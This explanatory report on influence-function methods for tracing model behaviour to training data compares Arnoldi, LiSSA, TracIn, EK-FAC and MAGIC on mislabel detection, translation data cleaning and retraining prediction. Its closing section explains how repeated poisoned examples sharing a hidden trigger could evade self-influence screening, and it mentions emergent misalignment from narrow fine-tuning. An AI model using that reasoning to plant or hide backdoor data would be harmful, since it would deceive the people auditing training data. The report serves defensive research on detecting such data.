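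Schioppa and colleagues also applied Arnoldi iteration to the inverse of H on the 800,000-parameter network, to keep the directions with the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest. Each Arnoldi step then required its own 50-step LiSSA calculation, which made the setup about 50 times slower. They measured results by average precision, which is 100 when a ranking puts every wrong label first. With ten directions, the inverse version scored 91.9, compared with 84.0 for the ordinary version. With 100 directions, it was no better than the ordinary version, which scored about 93.

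Mucsányi and colleagues summarize this test as showing that the inverse version performs worse. It was slower, but with ten directions it was better at finding wrong labels. The test was also weak for the flattest directions, because after only 50 steps LiSSA gives nearly the same weight to all directions below a certain curvature, so Arnoldi iteration could not have distinguished the flattest of them.

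## How accurate were the fast scores, and do they find bad training data?

On the 800,000-parameter digit classifier, Arnoldi iteration was much faster than LiSSA but somewhat less accurate at finding wrong labels. Two methods that ignore curvature were even faster and did at least as well as Arnoldi. Schioppa and colleagues again gave random labels to 20% of the images, so ranking the images at random would give an average precision (AP) of about 20.

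| Method | Setup | Scoring | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | none | 42 s | 98.7 |
| LiSSA, ten steps per image | none | 4,900 s | 95.0 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | none | 5 s | 94.0 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | none | 1.9 s | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 353 s | 1.9 s | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 10 directions | none | 0.2 s | 87.7 |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 353 s | 0.2 s | 84.0 |

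Random projection compresses the gradients along random directions and compares them without a Hessian. It estimates the same quantity as TracIn with the last checkpoint, so both reach about 94. LiSSA's result is weak evidence about the exact influence formula, because ten steps are far too few to account for the flat directions.

On all 60,000 MNIST images, ten times as many as in this test, TracIn with ten checkpoints would take about 420 seconds and Arnoldi with ten directions about 355, including setup. Arnoldi therefore becomes faster than TracIn at roughly the size of the full MNIST dataset.

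Schioppa and colleagues also trained the network for 100 passes through the data instead of ten. Without a penalty on large parameters, it overfitted, and AP fell to 42.3 for Arnoldi with 100 directions and 39.9 for TracIn with the last checkpoint. TracIn with ten checkpoints still reached 72.1, probably because the earlier checkpoints were saved before the network had memorized the wrong labels.

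### Cleaning translation data

Curvature made a clearer difference in machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a translation model on the 6 million German-English sentence pairs of WMT17, a standard dataset. They drew 4,096 of these pairs and shuffled the English sentences among 256 of them, so the translations no longer matched. A random order would have an AP of about 6. With 20 directions, Arnoldi reached 54.4 and random projection 28.0. When they used only the last three layers of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, Arnoldi's AP fell to 28.5.

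A more practical test used Paracrawl, a set of 100 million German-English pairs from the web. Many are in the wrong language, are only partial translations, or copy the source text. The WMT17 model scored 2.2 million pairs an hour on a 16-core TPUv2, so the whole set would take about 45 hours. Schioppa and colleagues then trained new models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

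| Training data | Share of Paracrawl | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 17.8 |
| Pairs that pass simple rules on length, copying and language | 14% | 22.6 |
| Lowest self-influence, random projection | 10% | 28.6 |
| Lowest self-influence, Arnoldi | 10% | 30.8 |
| Lowest self-influence, random projection | 1% | 8.7 |
| Lowest self-influence, Arnoldi | 1% | 19.6 |

Random projection accounts for 10.8 of the 13 points that Arnoldi gained over the full dataset. Most of the benefit therefore came from ranking by gradients, and about two points came from curvature. Keeping only 1% of the pairs was too strict. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the remaining pairs, such as "Statistik Schweiz" with "Statistics Switzerland", were too simple to teach the model much.

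Filtering by self-influence also improved data that a much stronger system had already cleaned. Training on the pairs selected by Microsoft's winning entry in a 2018 filtering contest gave a BLEU of 36.3, and filtering those pairs further with Arnoldi raised the score to 37.4.

In both translation tests, the model had never trained on the bad pairs being scored, so the scores measured how strongly it would react to a pair rather than how much it had relied on that pair. A mismatched translation should also have a high loss, which takes much less compute to calculate, but Schioppa and colleagues do not report how well ranking by loss would have worked.

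### Image classifiers

Curvature gave no clear advantage on the largest model, the image classifier ViT-L32. Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, changed the labels of 10% of the test images, and ranked the images by self-influence. Random projection had the higher AP in four of six settings, including both that use the whole model (59.0 against 57.0, and 59.2 against 57.4), although Schioppa and colleagues write that Arnoldi wins by a small margin. Arnoldi had the best single result, 64.4, with ten directions and the top tenth of the parameters, but it dropped to 61.3 with 20 directions. They suggest that accounting for curvature may be unnecessary for this task and model.

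They also ranked the photographs in ImageNet, a large and fairly clean dataset, by self-influence. The highest-ranked photographs were mislabeled, ambiguous or cluttered. Removing them and retraining hurt accuracy less than removing the same number of images with low self-influence. This fits the idea that low-scoring images are typical examples, from which a model learns what most images of a kind have in common.

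### Shuffled labels and human mistakes

Random label changes are easy to create but may not resemble the mistakes people make. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) examined both kinds of error. Sokolov also worked on the original Arnoldi method, so the test is not fully independent.

They first checked whether the rankings were stable. They fine-tuned the same question-answering model twice, with different batch sizes, data orders and starting parameters. The two Arnoldi rankings had a correlation of 0.80, and 78% of the examples in the top tenth of one were also in the top tenth of the other. For a translation model on Paracrawl, the correlation was 0.77 but the overlap was only 45%. TracIn's rankings correlated more strongly than Arnoldi's in all four comparisons.

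Changing the model had a larger effect. The correlation fell to 0.62 with a larger version of the question-answering model and to 0.59 with a different attention mechanism. This makes it risky to use one model's ranking to clean another model's data.

Removing the examples with the highest self-influence helped mainly when the test data came from a different source than the training data. For a model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers, removing the top 5% of training examples raised the score on a separate trivia dataset from 20.6 to 23.5 out of 100. Removing the top 10% lowered the score on test questions from Natural Questions from 64.0 to 63.1. Bejan and colleagues suggest that test data from the same source contains the same systematic errors as the training data, so learning those errors improves the model's score.

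Human experts had judged 205 of the Natural Questions examples, and none of those with wrong labels ranked in the top 20% by self-influence. Bejan and colleagues also shuffled the labels of 10% of the training data. The top 30% of the ranking then contained 94% of the shuffled examples, but the top 20% contained only 29%, not much more than a random order would give. Someone checking from the top would therefore have to check more than a fifth of the dataset to find most of even these artificial errors.

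One possible explanation is that human mistakes often resemble one another. Suppose that k of n training examples have the same gradient g, at right angles to all the other gradients, and that H is the average of g gᵀ over the training set. The curvature along g is then k|g|²/n, so each of these examples has a self-influence of

|g|² / (k|g|²/n) = n/k

A mistake that occurs 100 times gets one hundredth of the score of a mistake that occurs once, because each copy makes the others less surprising. Randomly shuffling labels produces fewer groups of repeated mistakes.

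Bejan and colleagues got better results by dividing the ranking into equal parts and having an algorithm learn, during training, how often to draw from each. On a dataset of toxic comments, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 67.4 to 70.6. Removing the top 5% of the ranking instead gave 67.2.

### Predicting what retraining would do

Explaining a prediction is a harder test than finding errors, because the scores have to predict how a model's output would change with different training data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well they do this. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data, often half of it. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the model's output on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no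 better than chance.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) independently compared the methods in *dattri*. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, Arnoldi beat chance but trailed LiSSA and conjugate gradients, another iterative way to compute inverse-Hessian products. On a neural network with 110,000 parameters, LiSSA and conjugate gradients still beat chance on LDS, while Arnoldi was close to random. Arnoldi was still better than chance at finding wrong labels in the same dataset. These results are compatible because a wrong label often produces a large gradient, which is enough to raise self-influence, while predicting the effect of retraining also requires the right weight for each direction.

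On models with 5 to 13 million parameters, Arnoldi and the other influence-function methods exceeded the time or memory that Deng and colleagues had available. This was probably due more to their software and budget than to Arnoldi iteration itself, which Schioppa and colleagues had run on 300 million parameters. For 13 million parameters, storing 200 vectors takes only about 11 gigabytes. Deng and colleagues also tuned each method's settings only mildly, so more tuning might have improved the results.

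Arnoldi's LDS is probably low partly because it leaves out the flat directions. Wang and colleagues tested how much these directions matter on two image datasets by computing influence only within directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. They lowered the threshold in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001, and LDS was much higher when they included the flatter directions. They did not run Arnoldi itself but cite it as a method that may discard such directions.

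Influence scores would have some error even with an exact Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues (2023) compared two training runs that differ only in the weight of one example. Each step of size η multiplies the gap between the runs' parameters along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, and the reweighted example shifts it slightly. The gap therefore grows where the curvature is negative. With λ = −5 and η = 0.01, it grows by 5% per step, or more than a hundredfold in 100 steps if the curvature stays the same.

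The influence formula assumes that the gap between the two runs stays small, so its predictions get worse as retraining continues, even if both runs use the same random choices. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general. They also corrected wrong predictions by taking a few gradient steps on influential examples, much as Guo and colleagues had done with FastIF.

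### Curvature methods after Arnoldi

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with about 50 billion parameters by using another approximation of the Hessian, called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and works in three steps:

1. Build one small matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and another for the gradients at its outputs.
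2. Combine each eigenvector of the first matrix with each eigenvector of the second. These combinations serve as approximate eigenvectors of the layer's Hessian.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each combination, and use it as the eigenvalue.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC instead uses two smaller matrices with a million entries each. It also gives every direction an approximate eigenvalue, including the flat directions that Arnoldi drops. But it ignores interactions between layers, and the accuracy of its eigenvectors depends on how nearly independent a layer's inputs and output gradients are.

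*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better scores, using networks small enough for the exact calculation and about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian generally had the highest LDS, followed by EK-FAC and then by K-FAC, which skips the third step. The differences shrank as training neared convergence. Hong and colleagues discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value even from the exact Hessian, a far milder truncation than Arnoldi's.

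Wang and colleagues also use EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA, in a method called ASTRA. For an image classifier, averaging ASTRA's scores over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the most influential examples for a language model's prediction have the property that the prediction depends on. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and selected test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. The most influential examples for these cases should include many of the sentences left out of the other model's training data. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Comparing gradients without curvature was the weakest method overall.

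Even the best scores varied widely in accuracy. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a plain word search reached 100%. For facts, no method exceeded 35%.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is still missing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and checked each method against 400 retrained models. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE, which approximates the training run in a few segments, reached 0.39. MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, reached 0.98. MAGIC's score shows that small changes to the data can have predictable effects, at least in fine-tuning, so most of EK-FAC's error comes from its approximations. But MAGIC needs the whole training run, so researchers cannot use it to study the original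 training of a model released only as a final checkpoint. None of these later comparisons includes Arnoldi.

### Planted examples

An attacker who poisons a dataset chooses the bad examples, so results for random label errors may not apply to poisoned data. The attacker might add 100 examples that pair the same hidden trigger with the same wrong label. If they share a gradient, the n/k formula gives each one hundredth of the self-influence of a lone error, and a screen for high self-influence could miss them. Schioppa and colleagues tested Arnoldi iteration on random errors and web noise, so their experiments do not measure how well it finds planted data.

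Searching for the causes of a known bad output avoids part of this problem. In the same simplified case, each planted example has an influence of n/k on a query that shares its gradient, while examples with gradients at right angles to the query's have none. The planted examples would therefore rank first, even though each has a modest score. However, someone has to notice the bad output first.

Quirke and colleagues give some evidence that this kind of search can find harmful data, though no attacker had tried to hide it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on text that included biosecurity material, then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. They also describe a study of emergent misalignment,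 in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave more broadly. Removing the training examples that most influenced the misbehavior reduced it about as much as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful text.
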